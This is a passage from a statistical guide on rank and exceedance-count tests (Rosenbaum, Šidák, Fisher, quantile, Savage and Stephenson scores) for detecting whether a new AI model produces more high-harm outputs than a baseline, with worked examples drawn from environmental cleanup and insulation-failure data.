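Environmental statisticians use the same count in what they call the slippage test. They compare soil from a possibly polluted site with clean background soil from nearby, and count the site measurements above the highest background measurement. A spill may affect only part of a site, so the highest readings can rise while the median stays normal, much as a new model may misbehave on only a few prompts. The test also works when many readings are too low for the instrument to measure, as long as the highest background reading is not one of them. For the same reason, it works when a judge gives thousands of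 harmless outputs a score of zero.

These statisticians usually run the rank-sum test as well, because it is better at detecting low-level contamination spread over the whole site. They do not conclude from a low slippage count that the site is clean. Someone who runs both tests at the 5% level and acts if either is significant has an overall false-positive rate of up to 10%.

### Tests that also count at the harmless end

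Several related tests also use the lowest scores. Let A be the number of new outputs that score above every baseline output, which is Rosenbaum's count, and let B be the number of baseline outputs that score below every new output. Exchanging the models gives A′, the number of baseline outputs above every new output, and B′, the number of new outputs below every baseline output. At least one of A and A′ must be zero, and the same is true of B and B′.

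- Tukey's quick test (1959) uses A + B, but sets the total to zero unless both A and B are positive.
- Haga's test uses A + B − A′ − B′, so evidence at one end can cancel evidence at the other.
- Šidák's E-test uses the smaller of A and B, minus the smaller of A′ and B′.

To get an E of k or more, the top k scores must all be new and the bottom k must all come from the baseline. The remaining m + n − 2k scores then include m − k baseline ones, which can occupy any of the remaining places. Šidák therefore has

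P(E ≥ k) = C(m + n − 2k, m − k) / C(m + n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For large equal samples this approaches 4 to the power −k, because the scores have to fall the right way at both ends. An E of 2 has a probability of about 6.2% and an E of 3 about 1.6%, so the 5% level requires 3.

Šidák illustrates the test with nine values. One group has 28, 36, 42, 48 and 49, and the other has 14, 22, 24 and 34. Four values in the first group are above 34, and three in the second are below 28. If the first group comes from the new model, A = 4, B = 3 and E = 3. (Šidák labels the groups the other way round and gets −3.) The probability is C(3, 1)/C(9, 4) = 3/126, or 2.4%.

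The critical values stay small however many outputs the evaluator collects. *Two-sample rank tests based on exceeding observations* (Stoimenova, 2007) shows that the variance of E approaches 10/9 for large samples of equal size, and that E does not approach a normal distribution. An evaluator should therefore use the exact formula rather than convert E to a z-score. The paper also studies M, the larger of n − A and m − B in the notation here. When the samples are equal in size, M is the sample size minus the smaller of A and B, so a low M is the same evidence as a high E.

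Two engineering examples show how much the choice of test can matter. *Šidák-type tests for the two-sample problem based on precedence and exceedance statistics* (Stoimenova and Balakrishnan, 2016) uses the lifetimes of insulating fluid under high voltage in two groups, with ten units in each group. *A class of Šidák-type tests based on maximal precedence and exceedance statistic* (Chakraborty, Cui and Xie, 2022) uses the voltages at which two types of cable insulation failed, with 20 specimens of each type. The table gives exact one-sided p-values, with the higher-valued group in each example treated as the new model.

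| Data | A (above the other group's highest) | B (below the other group's lowest) | Rosenbaum | Tukey | E-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine values | 4 | 3 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Insulating fluid | 3 | 5 | 10.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Cable insulation | 10 | 3 | 0.02% | 0.05% | 1.7% |

For the insulating fluid, most of the evidence is at the low end, which Rosenbaum's test doesn't use. For the cable, the ten values at the top are strong evidence by themselves, but the E-test uses only the smaller count, so its result is the same as if there were three.

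Both ends are useful when the whole distribution shifts, which is the change Šidák considered. Suppose baseline scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the new model's scores are all 0.01 higher. The two distributions are identical between 0.01 and 1. Only new outputs can score above 1, and only baseline outputs can score below 0.01, so all the evidence is at the ends. Šidák notes that for a small shift of this kind, the smaller of A and B gives the most powerful test that uses only ranks.

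A tail shift, by contrast, does not change the harmless end. Suppose again that each model supplies 5,000 outputs and six new ones exceed the baseline's worst, but the two lowest scores also come from the new model. Rosenbaum's p-value is still 1.6%. Tukey's total and E are both zero, because B is zero. Haga's count is 6 − 2 = 4, and its p-value is about 15%. E can reach 3 only if the three lowest scores all come from the baseline, which happens one time in eight if the models do not differ at the harmless end. The E-test would therefore miss the change at least 87% of the time, even if a hundred new outputs exceeded the baseline's worst.

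Haga's test is even less suitable if the new model's ordinary outputs improve while its tail gets heavier. If those outputs score 0.02 instead of 0.03, thousands may fall below the baseline's lowest score. B′ would then be in the thousands, and Haga's count would be strongly negative however many harmful outputs the new model has added.

Tukey intended his test for quick use in the field, and its threshold is easy to remember. According to Fay, a total of 6 is enough for significance at the one-sided 5% level with equal samples of 9 to 24. Tukey defended the test by its "practical power", meaning its power multiplied by the probability that anyone will use it. He also advised using a more sensitive test "if a delicate and critical decision is to be made". Releasing a new model is surely such a decision, and an evaluator who has scored 10,000 outputs has a computer and doesn't need a test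 simple enough to do by hand.

Later extensions use evidence from both ends of the score range. Stoimenova and Balakrishnan add the counts at the two ends but measure them from scores slightly inside the extremes, which makes the total less sensitive to a few stray values. They tested this on a change that replaces the probability of exceeding each score with its square root, so that 1% becomes 10% and 50% becomes 71%. With 100 observations in each sample, skipping the five most extreme at each end raised the power from 79% to 96%. But this change moves the middle of the distribution as well as the tail, so the gain is little evidence of how the test performs when only the tail shifts.

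Evaluators should also check the critical values that Stoimenova and Balakrishnan print. For 40 observations in each sample and no skipping, they give a 5% critical value of 6 and reject at or above it. When the populations are identical, however, the probability of a total of at least 6 is 5.7%. The evaluator should therefore require at least 7, which lowers the probability to 3.1%.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead count how many of one sample's values fall into each gap between the other sample's most extreme values. They take the largest count at each end and add the two. Many values falling into a single gap may itself be a sign that the distributions differ, and a total count doesn't show this. For harm scores, this test has the same drawback as the others, since one of the two counts comes from the harmless end.

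### When the baseline's worst score is wrong

One wrong score for a baseline output can erase all the evidence in Rosenbaum's test. Suppose each model produces 5,000 outputs, and nine of the new model's outputs score above the baseline's worst score of 0.90. The p-value is about 0.2%. If the judge had mistakenly given one harmless baseline output a score of 0.99, above all nine, the count would have been zero. If the mistaken score had been 0.95, with four new outputs above it, the p-value would have been 6.2%. A wrong score for a new output has less effect because it changes the count by at most one.

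When harm is rare, the baseline's highest-scoring output may well be a false alarm. To correct for this, the evaluator can have people read the combined list from the top without seeing which model produced each output. They discard false alarms from either model and stop at the first baseline output that is actually harmful. Someone else has to tell them when they reach it, so that they stay blind to the labels. The corrected count is the number of harmful new outputs above that baseline output. The same formula gives its p-value because, if the models do not differ, any h outputs chosen without regard to the labels are equally likely to be all new.

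Discarding suspicious scores from the baseline alone is unsafe. If an evaluator always dropped the baseline's highest score and still required five exceedances, the false-positive rate with large samples of equal size would rise from 3.1% to 10.9%. There would be five exceedances whenever at most one of the top six scores came from the baseline, which happens in 7 of the 64 equally likely arrangements.

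An extreme baseline score can also be correct, and then it is evidence that the baseline has a heavy tail of its own. Stoimenova and Balakrishnan simulated 100 values from each of two populations to show how outliers can hide a difference. In the first population, 95% of values came from a bell curve centred on 5 and the rest from one centred on 8. In the second, 95% came from a curve centred on 6 and the rest from one centred on 3. All the curves had a standard deviation of 1. Counting from the extremes gave a total of 1, far short of significance. Skipping the 15 most extreme values at each end gave 66, well above their critical value of 45.

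They treat the first result as a failure, which is reasonable if the outliers are errors. But if the outliers were correct harm scores and the first population were the baseline, the result would be an argument against skipping. The baseline would score above 9 about 0.8% of the time and the new model about 0.13%, which makes the baseline about six times as likely to produce the worst outputs. The significant result reflects the rise in ordinary scores. The evaluator needs to read the outputs to know whether the outliers are errors or correct scores.

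A baseline output with the maximum harm score also reduces Rosenbaum's count to zero. Fay reports a suggestion to count each tied observation as half. This has little effect when ties are rare, but it is badly misleading when many outputs share the maximum score. If two identical models each had 40 outputs at the maximum, the count would be 20, and the formula would give that a probability of about one in a million.

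## Counting outputs above a lower threshold

One wrong score can reduce Rosenbaum's count to zero, and the test often misses a moderate rise in harmful outputs. A lower threshold includes more outputs in the count. The evaluator can set the threshold at a score with a known meaning, at one of the baseline's highest scores, or at a chosen rank from the top of the combined list of scores. The examples below use one invented comparison with 5,000 independent outputs from each model.

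### A score fixed in advance

Suppose the judge is told to score an output above 0.9 only if it gives usable help with a serious crime, and the evaluator chooses 0.9 as the threshold before seeing any scores. The results form a two-by-two table.

| | Above 0.9 | 0.9 or below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 4 | 4,996 | 5,000 |
| New model | 13 | 4,987 | 5,000 |
| Both | 17 | 9,983 | 10,000 |

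Fisher's exact test takes the total of 17 exceedances as given. If the models do not differ, those 17 are a random selection from the 10,000 outputs. The probability that exactly h of them come from the new model is

P(h) = C(K, h) × C(m + n − K, n − h) / C(m + n, n),

where K is the total number of exceedances and C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the ways to place h "new" labels among the exceedances and the other n − h among the remaining outputs, and the denominator counts all the ways to place the n labels. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of h red cards in a hand dealt from a shuffled pack.

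Adding the probabilities for 13 through 17 gives a p-value of 2.4%. The bell-curve calculation from the 50-against-100 example gives a z of 2.2 and a p-value of 1.4%, which is too low. The exact calculation is therefore better when exceedances are few.

With so few exceedances, Fisher's test is also stricter than the 5% level implies, because the count can only change in whole steps. If 12 of the 17 had come from the new model, the p-value would have been 7.2%, so the evaluator needs at least 13 for a significant result, and the actual false-positive rate is 2.4%. With only four exceedances in total, no result can be significant at the 5% level, since the p-value is 6.2% even if all four come from the new model.

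Fisher's test assumes that the two sets of outputs are independent. If both models answered the same prompts once each, McNemar's test is usually more powerful.

### One of the baseline's highest scores

Any of the baseline's top scores can serve as the threshold in Rosenbaum's count. The evaluator chooses a number r in advance, finds the baseline's r-th highest score, and counts the new model's outputs that score above it. Setting r = 1 gives Rosenbaum's test.

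To find the probability of a count of exactly h, imagine the combined list sorted from the worst output down. The baseline's r-th output must come right after h new outputs and r − 1 baseline ones, which can appear in any order. The other n − h new outputs and m − r baseline ones follow it, also in any order. If the models do not differ, every arrangement is equally likely, so

P(h) = C(h + r − 1, h) × C(m + n − r − h, n − h) / C(m + n, n).

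Tables of this distribution have existed since 1954, but only for small samples of equal size. Evaluators with thousands of outputs can instead use any program for Fisher's test. At least h new outputs score above the baseline's r-th highest score exactly when at least h of the top h + r − 1 outputs are new. The p-value is therefore the one Fisher's test gives when r − 1 baseline outputs and h new outputs exceed a threshold.

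In the running example, suppose the baseline's tenth-highest score is 0.84 and 21 of the new model's outputs score above it. We would expect about 10 if the models did not differ. Fisher's test, comparing the 9 baseline outputs above 0.84 with the new model's 21, gives a p-value of 2.1%. The smallest count that is significant at the 5% level is 19, with a p-value of 4.3%, while 18 gives 6.1%. The table shows the smallest significant count for other values of r, with 5,000 outputs from each model.

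| Baseline score used as the threshold (r) | New outputs needed above it | Needed count divided by r |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 5 | 5.00 |
| 2nd highest | 7 | 3.50 |
| 5th | 12 | 2.40 |
| 10th | 19 | 1.90 |
| 20th | 32 | 1.60 |
| 50th | 68 | 1.36 |
| 100th | 125 | 1.25 |

The last column is roughly the tail ratio that the evaluator has to observe. Stoimenova and Balakrishnan (2011), in *On the Joint Distribution of Precedences and Exceedances for the Two-Sample Problem*, explain that in large samples, the baseline's r-th highest score is close to the score that the baseline exceeds with probability r/m, and the share of new outputs above it is close to the new model's probability of exceeding that score. With equal sample sizes, 21 new outputs above the baseline's tenth-highest score therefore suggest a tail ratio of about 2.1 near 0.84.

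A single wrong score now affects the result much less. If the judge mistakenly gave a harmless baseline output 0.99, the threshold would rise from the tenth-highest baseline score to what had been the ninth-highest. If two of the new model's outputs scored between those values, the count would fall from 21 to 19 and still be significant.

Engineers use a version of this count that starts from the lowest values, called a precedence test, to compare product lifetimes. The shortest-lived products fail first, so engineers can end the experiment after a set number of failures. Evaluators who have people check the judge's scores can also stop early, ending the blind reading of the combined list at the baseline's tenth confirmed harmful output.

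### The worst outputs of both models together

The evaluator can also take a fixed number of the highest scores in the combined list, such as the top 50, and count how many belong to the new model. Johnson, Verrill and Moore proposed this in 1987 as the quantile test. Gilbert and Simpson's *Statistical Methods for Evaluating the Attainment of Cleanup Standards* (1992) adapted it for the US Environmental Protection Agency to check whether cleaned-up soil was as clean as soil from a nearby reference area.

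The null distribution is the same as in Fisher's test, with K set to 50. In the running example, the expected number of top 50 outputs from the new model is 25, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If 32 are from the new model, the exact p-value is 3.2%.

Gilbert and Simpson apply the test to measurements of a chlorinated pollutant, 47 from a reference area and 77 from a cleaned-up site. The rank-sum test gave a z of −1.17, because the site's readings ranked slightly lower on average than the reference area's. Yet the nine highest readings all came from the site. The highest was 168.64 parts per billion, compared with 1.33 for the highest reference reading. The probability of nine out of nine is

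77/124 × 76/123 × … × 69/116 = 1.14%.

(Gilbert and Simpson print 1.17%, which the documentation of EnvStats' *quantileTest*, a function for the statistical language R, corrects.)

Sixteen site readings were above every reference reading. Rosenbaum's test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.025%, far stronger evidence than the quantile test's 1.14%. The quantile test uses only the top nine readings, so its p-value cannot fall below 1.14%, however many site readings are above the highest reference reading.

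Johnson and colleagues had a theoretical reason for counting. They looked for the most powerful rank test when a small part of one population shifts upwards. The best test depends on how the scores are distributed, but according to EnvStats it is a simple count when the probability densities take only two values. The 50-against-100 example is essentially of this kind, since scores above the threshold are more likely under the new model than under the baseline by one constant factor, and scores below it are less likely by another.

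In their simulations with bell-curve data, the quantile test did better than the rank-sum test when the affected part shifted by at least two standard deviations. Gilbert and Simpson ran a similar comparison, with 50 measurements from each area. Their quantile test rejected the null hypothesis when at least eight of the ten highest measurements came from the site. The table shows how much of the site had to be contaminated for each test to reach 70% power.

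| Rise in the contaminated part (standard deviations) | Share of site needed, quantile test | Share of site needed, rank-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 22% |
| 3 | 16% | 26% |
| 2 | 24% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 35% |
| 1 | 68% | 48% |

The quantile test can detect severe contamination in a smaller area than the rank-sum test can, but the reverse is true for slight contamination. The differences look modest partly because the contaminated shares are so large. In the 50-against-100 example, where the count did far better than the rank-sum test, the rise was only one percentage point.

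Gilbert and Simpson recommend running both the rank-sum test and the quantile test unless the pattern of contamination is known. When a fifth of the site was four standard deviations higher, running both at the 5% level detected it 93% of the time, compared with 68% for the rank-sum test alone at the 10% level. When the whole site was half a standard deviation higher, running both at the 5% level detected it 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the rank-sum test alone and 49% for the quantile test alone, each at the 10% level. Running both makes sense for soil, where any rise in pollution matters. It suits harm testing less well, because the rank-sum test can be significant when only the harmless outputs have changed.

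If other readings tie with the tenth-highest, Gilbert and Simpson enlarge the top group to include all of them and raise the required count by the number of readings added. This keeps the false-positive rate below its stated level, but they note that recalculating the required count can give the test more power. With a judge that grades outputs from 1 to 5, the "top ten" might grow to include every output graded 5. The quantile test would then be the same as Fisher's test with a threshold between 4 and 5.

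By default, the EnvStats software counts outputs in the upper half of the combined list, which makes the test identical to Mood's median test. For harm scores, nearly all of those outputs would be harmless.

When several outputs share a prompt, none of these formulas applies, and the evaluator should swap labels within prompts. A swap doesn't change the top 50 of the combined list, but it can change the baseline's tenth-highest score, so the evaluator has to recompute that score after each swap.

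### Choosing between them

A fixed threshold means the same thing in every study that uses the same judge. A developer can report that 0.08% of one model's outputs and 0.26% of the next one's gave usable help with a serious crime, and readers can compare these figures with a third model's a year later. But too few outputs may cross the threshold to compare the models well. If the baseline has none above 0.9 and the new model has three, the p-value is 12.5%, and the evaluator has learned little from 10,000 outputs.

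A threshold taken from the data guarantees that there are outputs to count, but those outputs may not be harmful. If only 12 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful, at least 88 of the top 100 are harmless, and a significant difference might mean only that the new model discusses sensitive subjects more often. The threshold also changes between studies. If each release is safer than the last, the baseline's tenth-worst output becomes milder, and "twice as many outputs above the threshold" describes a less serious problem each time.

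Counting more outputs makes the comparison more precise. In the table of critical counts, the new model's count must be nearly twice the expected count when r is 10, but only 1.25 times the expected count when r is 100. The extra precision helps only if the change extends far enough down the scale.

Suppose the new model is twice as likely as the baseline to produce each of the high scores, down to the baseline's hundredth-highest. The chance of a significant result is then about 54% with r = 10 and over 99% with r = 100. Suppose instead that only the worst outputs double, from 10 in the baseline to 20 in the new model, and the two models are identical below that. The chance is still about 54% with r = 10, but it falls to about 15% with r = 100. About 110 new outputs would score above the baseline's hundredth, and a significant result requires 125. The count still includes the ten extra harmful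 outputs, but they are hard to distinguish from chance variation in the number of milder outputs, which total 180 across the two models.

For a release decision, it is usually best to choose a threshold based on what the score means. The evaluator can check beforehand that enough outputs in an earlier baseline set exceed it. If too few do, a threshold set from the data is a reasonable substitute. The report should then give the threshold score and describe the outputs just above it, so that readers can judge whether the counted outputs are really harmful. The evaluator has to choose the rule before anyone compares the models, because trying several thresholds and reporting the best one produces extra false positives.

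Some outputs may be too serious to judge only by comparing the new model with the old one. Gilbert and Simpson add a "hot measurement" rule, under which any single reading above an agreed limit requires more cleaning, whatever the statistical tests show. According to EnvStats, the agency and the site's owner have to negotiate this limit. A developer could likewise decide that one working recipe for a nerve agent blocks a release, even if the old model would also have produced it.

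### Giving the worst outputs more weight

Any threshold treats an output just above it the same as the worst output, and ignores an output just below it. Rank tests can avoid this by giving every output a weight that depends on its place in the combined list of both models' outputs. The evaluator adds up the new model's weights and checks whether the total is surprisingly large. In the rank-sum test, the weight is the rank, so the difference between the worst output and the second-worst counts no more than the difference between two harmless outputs that are next to each other in the list.

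Savage scores rise faster near the top. If N is the total number of outputs and i is an output's rank, with 1 the lowest, the Savage score is

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − i + 1).

The average weight is 1. With 10,000 outputs, the worst has a weight of about 9.8, the second-worst 8.8 and the hundredth-worst about 4.6.

Stephenson scores let the evaluator decide how much weight the most harmful outputs get by choosing a whole number s. The output with rank i has weight C(i − 1, s − 1), or zero if i is less than s. With s = 2 the weight is i − 1, which makes the test equivalent to the rank-sum test. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, interpret the new model's total weight as the number of possible groups of s outputs from the combined list in which the worst output is from the new model.

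An example with four outputs from each model shows the difference. Of the eight outputs, the new model produced the two least harmful and the two most harmful.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | new | new | base | base | base | base | new | new |
| Savage score | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 2.72 |
| Stephenson score, s = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 35 |

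The new model's ranks add up to 18 out of 36, or half, so the rank-sum test shows no difference. Its Savage scores add up to 4.83 out of 8, or 60%, and its Stephenson scores to 55 out of 70, or 79%, so the worst output comes from the new model in 55 of the 70 possible groups of four. With only eight outputs, this result is not significant. Of the 70 ways to assign the labels, 15 give a Stephenson total of at least 55, so the p-value is 21%.

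Paul Rosenbaum, who is not the author of the 1954 tables, applied these scores to medical data in *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007). His examples included DNA damage among workers at aluminium plants and the effect of smoking during pregnancy on birth weight. When only a small fraction of people respond strongly, the most powerful rank tests use weights that are nearly flat for low responses and then rise steeply. Stephenson scores have a similar shape. *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022) describes a 1988 proof by Conover and Salsburg that Stephenson scores can themselves give the most powerful test against a small change of this kind.

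*Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017) notes that a Stephenson test can detect a harmful effect in some people even when the estimated average effect is beneficial. This matters when a new model has a lower average harm score but more extreme outputs. The one-sided test also remains valid if the new model is safer. Caughey and colleagues show that tests whose weights never fall as rank rises do not exceed their nominal false-positive rate when a treatment raises nobody's outcome. The same holds when the new model is no more likely than the baseline to exceed any given score.

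With thousands of outputs, the evaluator can convert the total to a z-score. If the models do not differ, the new model's weights are a random draw without replacement from the full set. The expected total is n times the average weight. Hussain and Tsagris (2025), in *Enhanced Lepage-type test statistics for location-scale shifts with right-skewed data*, derive the variance for a different set of rank weights, but the same formula works for any weights:

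variance of the total = σ² × mn / (m + n − 1),

where σ² is the variance of all m + n weights.

The next table gives the typical z for the 50-against-100 example, assuming the new model's exceedances are spread evenly among all 150.

| Test | Typical z |
|---|---|
| Rank-sum | 0.9 |
| Savage scores | 2.1 |
| Stephenson scores, s = 10 | 2.1 |
| Stephenson scores, s = 100 | 3.7 |
| Stephenson scores, s = 1,000 | 1.5 |
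| Count among the top 20 | 1.5 |
| Count among the top 150 | 4.1 |
| Count among the top 1,000 | 1.5 |

Counting at exactly the right place gives the strongest evidence, but counting far too high or far too low loses most of it. Stephenson scores with s = 100 do almost as well as the ideal count. A random group of 100 outputs contains an exceedance about 78% of the time, and the worst output in the group is new about 63% of the time. A group of 1,000 is too large, because its worst member is nearly always one of the 30 highest-scoring outputs, so the other exceedances hardly matter. (The bell-curve approximation is also poor when so few outputs carry the weight, and shuffling the labels is safer.)

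The choice of s therefore matters about as much as the choice of threshold. In *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment on teacher training to estimate how many teachers had benefited. The results suggested only a small minority with an unlucky choice of rank test, but roughly half with a test that combined several sets of weights.

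Their combined test is easy to adapt. The evaluator picks a few values of s in advance, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, calculates a z-score for each, and keeps the largest. To get the p-value, the evaluator shuffles the labels and finds the largest of the three z-scores again after each shuffle. The usual critical value would produce too many false positives, because it is meant for a single z-score. Since the three z-scores tend to rise and fall together, shuffling loses less power than a Bonferroni correction, which would multiply the smallest of the three p-values by three.

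Tied scores need a small adjustment to the weights. If 40 outputs share the maximum harm score, for example, each can receive the average of the 40 highest weights. Caughey and colleagues note that the total's null distribution then varies between data sets, so printed critical values don't apply and the p-value has to come from shuffling the labels.

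## What each kind of change, and a heavy tail, does to power

The power of a count test depends on the tail ratio at the threshold and on the number of exceedances. Suppose the baseline exceeds a high threshold with probability p and the new model with probability cp, where c is the tail ratio. On average the baseline produces mp exceedances and the new model produces ncp, so each exceedance comes from the new model with probability

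cn / (cn + m).

With samples of equal size this is c/(1 + c), or 2/3 when the tail ratio c is 2. The formula doesn't involve the scores or the shape of their distribution. If exceedances are rare, the number from the new model behaves like the number of heads in tosses of a coin that lands heads with this probability. The table gives the resulting power of a one-sided test at the 5% level for large samples of equal size.

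| Highest scores counted | Needed from the new model | Power if the tail ratio is 1.5 | Power if it is 2 | Power if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 30% | 62% |
| 50 | 32 | 34% | 71% | 97% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 96% | over 99% |

These figures assume that the same tail ratio holds for all the scores counted.

### More outputs do not rescue the test based on the worst score

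*The Power of Rank Tests* (Lehmann, 1953) defines simple classes of change for which the power of a rank test can be calculated exactly. In one of them, G = F^γ. When γ is a whole number, each new score is distributed like the highest of γ baseline scores. With γ = 2, the scores are distributed as if the new model wrote two baseline answers to every prompt and released the worse one. If the baseline exceeds a threshold with probability p, the new model exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², or about 2p when p is small. More generally, the tail ratio at high thresholds is about γ.

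This picture also gives the power of Rosenbaum's test, which counts the new outputs above the baseline's worst score. Imagine that each of the n new outputs stands for γ hidden baseline scores. Together with the m real baseline scores, that makes γn + m scores from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The worst output is therefore new with probability γn/(γn + m). Removing it, along with its hidden scores, leaves γ(n − 1) + m scores, and the same argument applies to the next-worst output. The probability that at least h new outputs score above the baseline's worst is

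γn/(γn + m) × γ(n − 1)/(γ(n − 1) + m) × … × γ(n − h + 1)/(γ(n − h + 1) + m).

The formula also holds when γ isn't a whole number, and γ = 1 gives back the p-value formula for the test.

For large samples of equal size, the product approaches (γ/(1 + γ))^h. With γ = 2 and the five exceedances that the 5% level requires, the power is 12.3% with 50 outputs from each model and 13.2% with 5,000, and larger samples do not raise it further. To reach 80% power, the tail ratio would have to be about 22. Collecting more baseline outputs raises the baseline's worst score, which cancels the benefit of collecting more new ones. On average, only about γ new outputs score above the baseline's worst, so a doubled tail produces about two exceedances, fewer than the five required.

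Simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues show the same plateau. In one, values from one population were ten times as likely as values from the other to exceed any very high level. A test that counted the first sample's values outside the second sample's range had 50% power with 10 observations in each sample, 52% with 20 and 53% with 30. Using the four outermost gaps at each end, instead of only the outermost one, raised the power with 30 observations to 74%.

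A change of the form G = F^γ affects much more than the tail. With γ = 2, the chance of exceeding the baseline's median rises from 50% to 75%, and a new score exceeds a baseline score two-thirds of the time. With 5,000 outputs from each model, the rank-sum test detects this easily, giving a z of about 29.

The low scores can also make a test look better at detecting a heavier tail than it is. When Chakraborty and colleagues set γ = 2, the power of the same outermost-gap test rose from 19% with 10 observations per sample to 42% with 30. This gain comes from the lowest scores. Some very low level has 1% of baseline outputs below it but only 0.01% of new ones, so more and more baseline outputs fall below the new model's lowest score as the samples grow. The test is picking up a difference among harmless outputs, so the 42% doesn't show how well it would detect an increase in harmful ones.

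*On the Lehmann Power Analysis for the Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test* argues that the result of a rank-sum test is hard to interpret in practice without a definite alternative and a power calculation. It recommends Lehmann's alternatives and tabulates the test's power against them. An evaluator comparing harm scores would still have to ask whether these alternatives are plausible, since they require the new model's ordinary outputs to get worse along with its extreme ones.

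### Adding the same amount to every score

In a location shift, every score rises by the same amount, δ. The new model then exceeds a threshold t whenever the corresponding baseline score would have exceeded t − δ. The tail ratio is

(1 − F(t − δ)) / (1 − F(t)),

and what happens to it at high thresholds depends on how quickly the baseline's tail falls.

In a bell curve, the tail falls faster and faster, so the ratio of the share of outputs above t − δ to the share above t grows without limit as t rises. An exponential tail falls by the same factor with each equal step, so the ratio is the same at every threshold above δ. In a power-law tail, the ratio is (t/(t − δ))^a, which approaches 1 as t rises because δ becomes small relative to t, just as adding 5 changes a score of 1,000 proportionally much less than a score of 10.

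The next table shows the tail ratio when every score rises by 0.3 standard deviations. The heavy-tailed example is Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tail probability falls roughly as x⁻³ for large x.

| Threshold, as a percentile of the baseline | Bell curve | Exponential | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 1.79 | 1.35 | 1.64 |
| 99th | 2.14 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
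| 99.9th | 2.63 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| 99.99th | 3.14 | 1.35 | 1.07 |

Rosenbaum's test is poor at detecting this shift, even when the scores follow a bell curve. With 5,000 outputs from each model, at least five of the new model's outputs exceed the baseline's worst just over 20% of the time for the bell curve, 6% for the exponential and 4% for the t-distribution. Two identical models would produce that result 3% of the time. The rank-sum test would almost certainly detect the shift in all three cases; for the bell curve, its z is about 14.

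Stoimenova and Balakrishnan cite Sen's 1965 paper, *On some asymptotic properties of a class of non-parametric tests*, as proving that tests that count scores above one of the baseline's highest are consistent against location shifts for distributions in the Gumbel domain of attraction. Consistent means that a test's power approaches 100% as the samples grow. This class includes both the bell curve and the exponential. For an exponential baseline, however, the tail ratio stays at 1.35, so the power of Rosenbaum's test stays at about 6% however many outputs the evaluator collects. The statement as they give it is therefore too broad, but their own use of it is sound because they apply it to a change whose tail ratio keeps growing.

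For the bell curve, it might seem best to count above as high a threshold as possible, because the tail ratio keeps rising. But exceedances become scarce faster than the ratio grows. To see this, let f(t) be the density of scores at the threshold, which is roughly the share of outputs per unit of score there. A small shift δ raises the exceedance probability by about δf(t). With n outputs from each model, the standard deviation of the difference between the two exceedance rates is √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the baseline's exceedance probability. A comparison of average scores would be looking for a difference of δ with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Dividing one z by the other and squaring gives the efficiency of the count,

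σ² f(t)² / (p(1 − p)).

An efficiency of 50% means that the count needs twice as many outputs as the comparison of averages to reach the same power. For a bell curve, the formula gives 64% for a threshold at the median, 22% at the 95th percentile, 7% at the 99th and 1% at the 99.9th. Counting above the 99th percentile would therefore take about 14 times as many outputs as comparing averages, or about 94 times as many if the scores follow the t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The 64% matches the figure for the median test in Mood's *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, which also gives 95% for the rank test.

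The kind of change therefore determines whether an evaluator should count exceedances or use the rank-sum test. The table gives the typical z for each test with 5,000 outputs from each model and exceedances counted above the baseline's 99th percentile.

| Change in the new model | Rank-sum test | Count test |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many outputs above the threshold, no other change | 0.9 | 4.1 |
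| Each score is the worse of two baseline scores | 29 | 4.1 |
| Every score 0.1 standard deviations higher, bell curve | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Every score 0.1 standard deviations higher, Student's t | 6.9 | 0.5 |

The count test gives the same z in the first two rows because the tail ratio and the number of exceedances are practically the same, even though the first change affects only a small share of outputs and the second affects the whole distribution. In the last two rows, a significant rank-sum result would be correct, but the number of extreme outputs has barely risen. With the t-distribution, the baseline would average 50 outputs above the threshold and the new model about 55.

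### Multiplying every score

Some open-ended scores change by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. If the score estimates the damage an output could do, for example, a more capable model might double the damage in every case. The new model's score then exceeds a threshold t whenever the corresponding baseline score exceeds t/2.

With a power-law tail, multiplying every score by s gives a tail ratio of s^a at high enough scores. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (Gui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines such a tail as one where, for any positive y, the chance of exceeding yt approaches y^(−a) times the chance of exceeding t as t grows. Setting y = 1/s gives the ratio. Doubling every score therefore gives a tail ratio of 8 if a = 3, 4 if a = 2, and only 1.4 if a = 0.5. In the first section's table of invented models, where a = 2, doubling each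 exceedance's distance above 10 gave ratios of 3.3 and 3.9, and the ratio approaches 4 at higher scores for the same reason.

Doubling all scores has a much greater effect when the tail is exponential. If 1% of baseline scores exceed a threshold, 10% of the new scores exceed it, a ratio of 10. At the baseline's 99.9th percentile, the ratio is about 32. So a heavier tail makes the change harder to detect with a count, whether all scores grow by the same factor or by the same amount.

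The logarithm of a power-law score has an exponential distribution, and multiplying the score by s adds log s to its logarithm. Doubling power-law scores is therefore equivalent to shifting exponential scores by a constant, so both changes give a constant tail ratio. The number of scores above the threshold is the same whether the evaluator uses the scores or their logarithms, as long as the threshold is converted too.

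### A tail that falls more slowly

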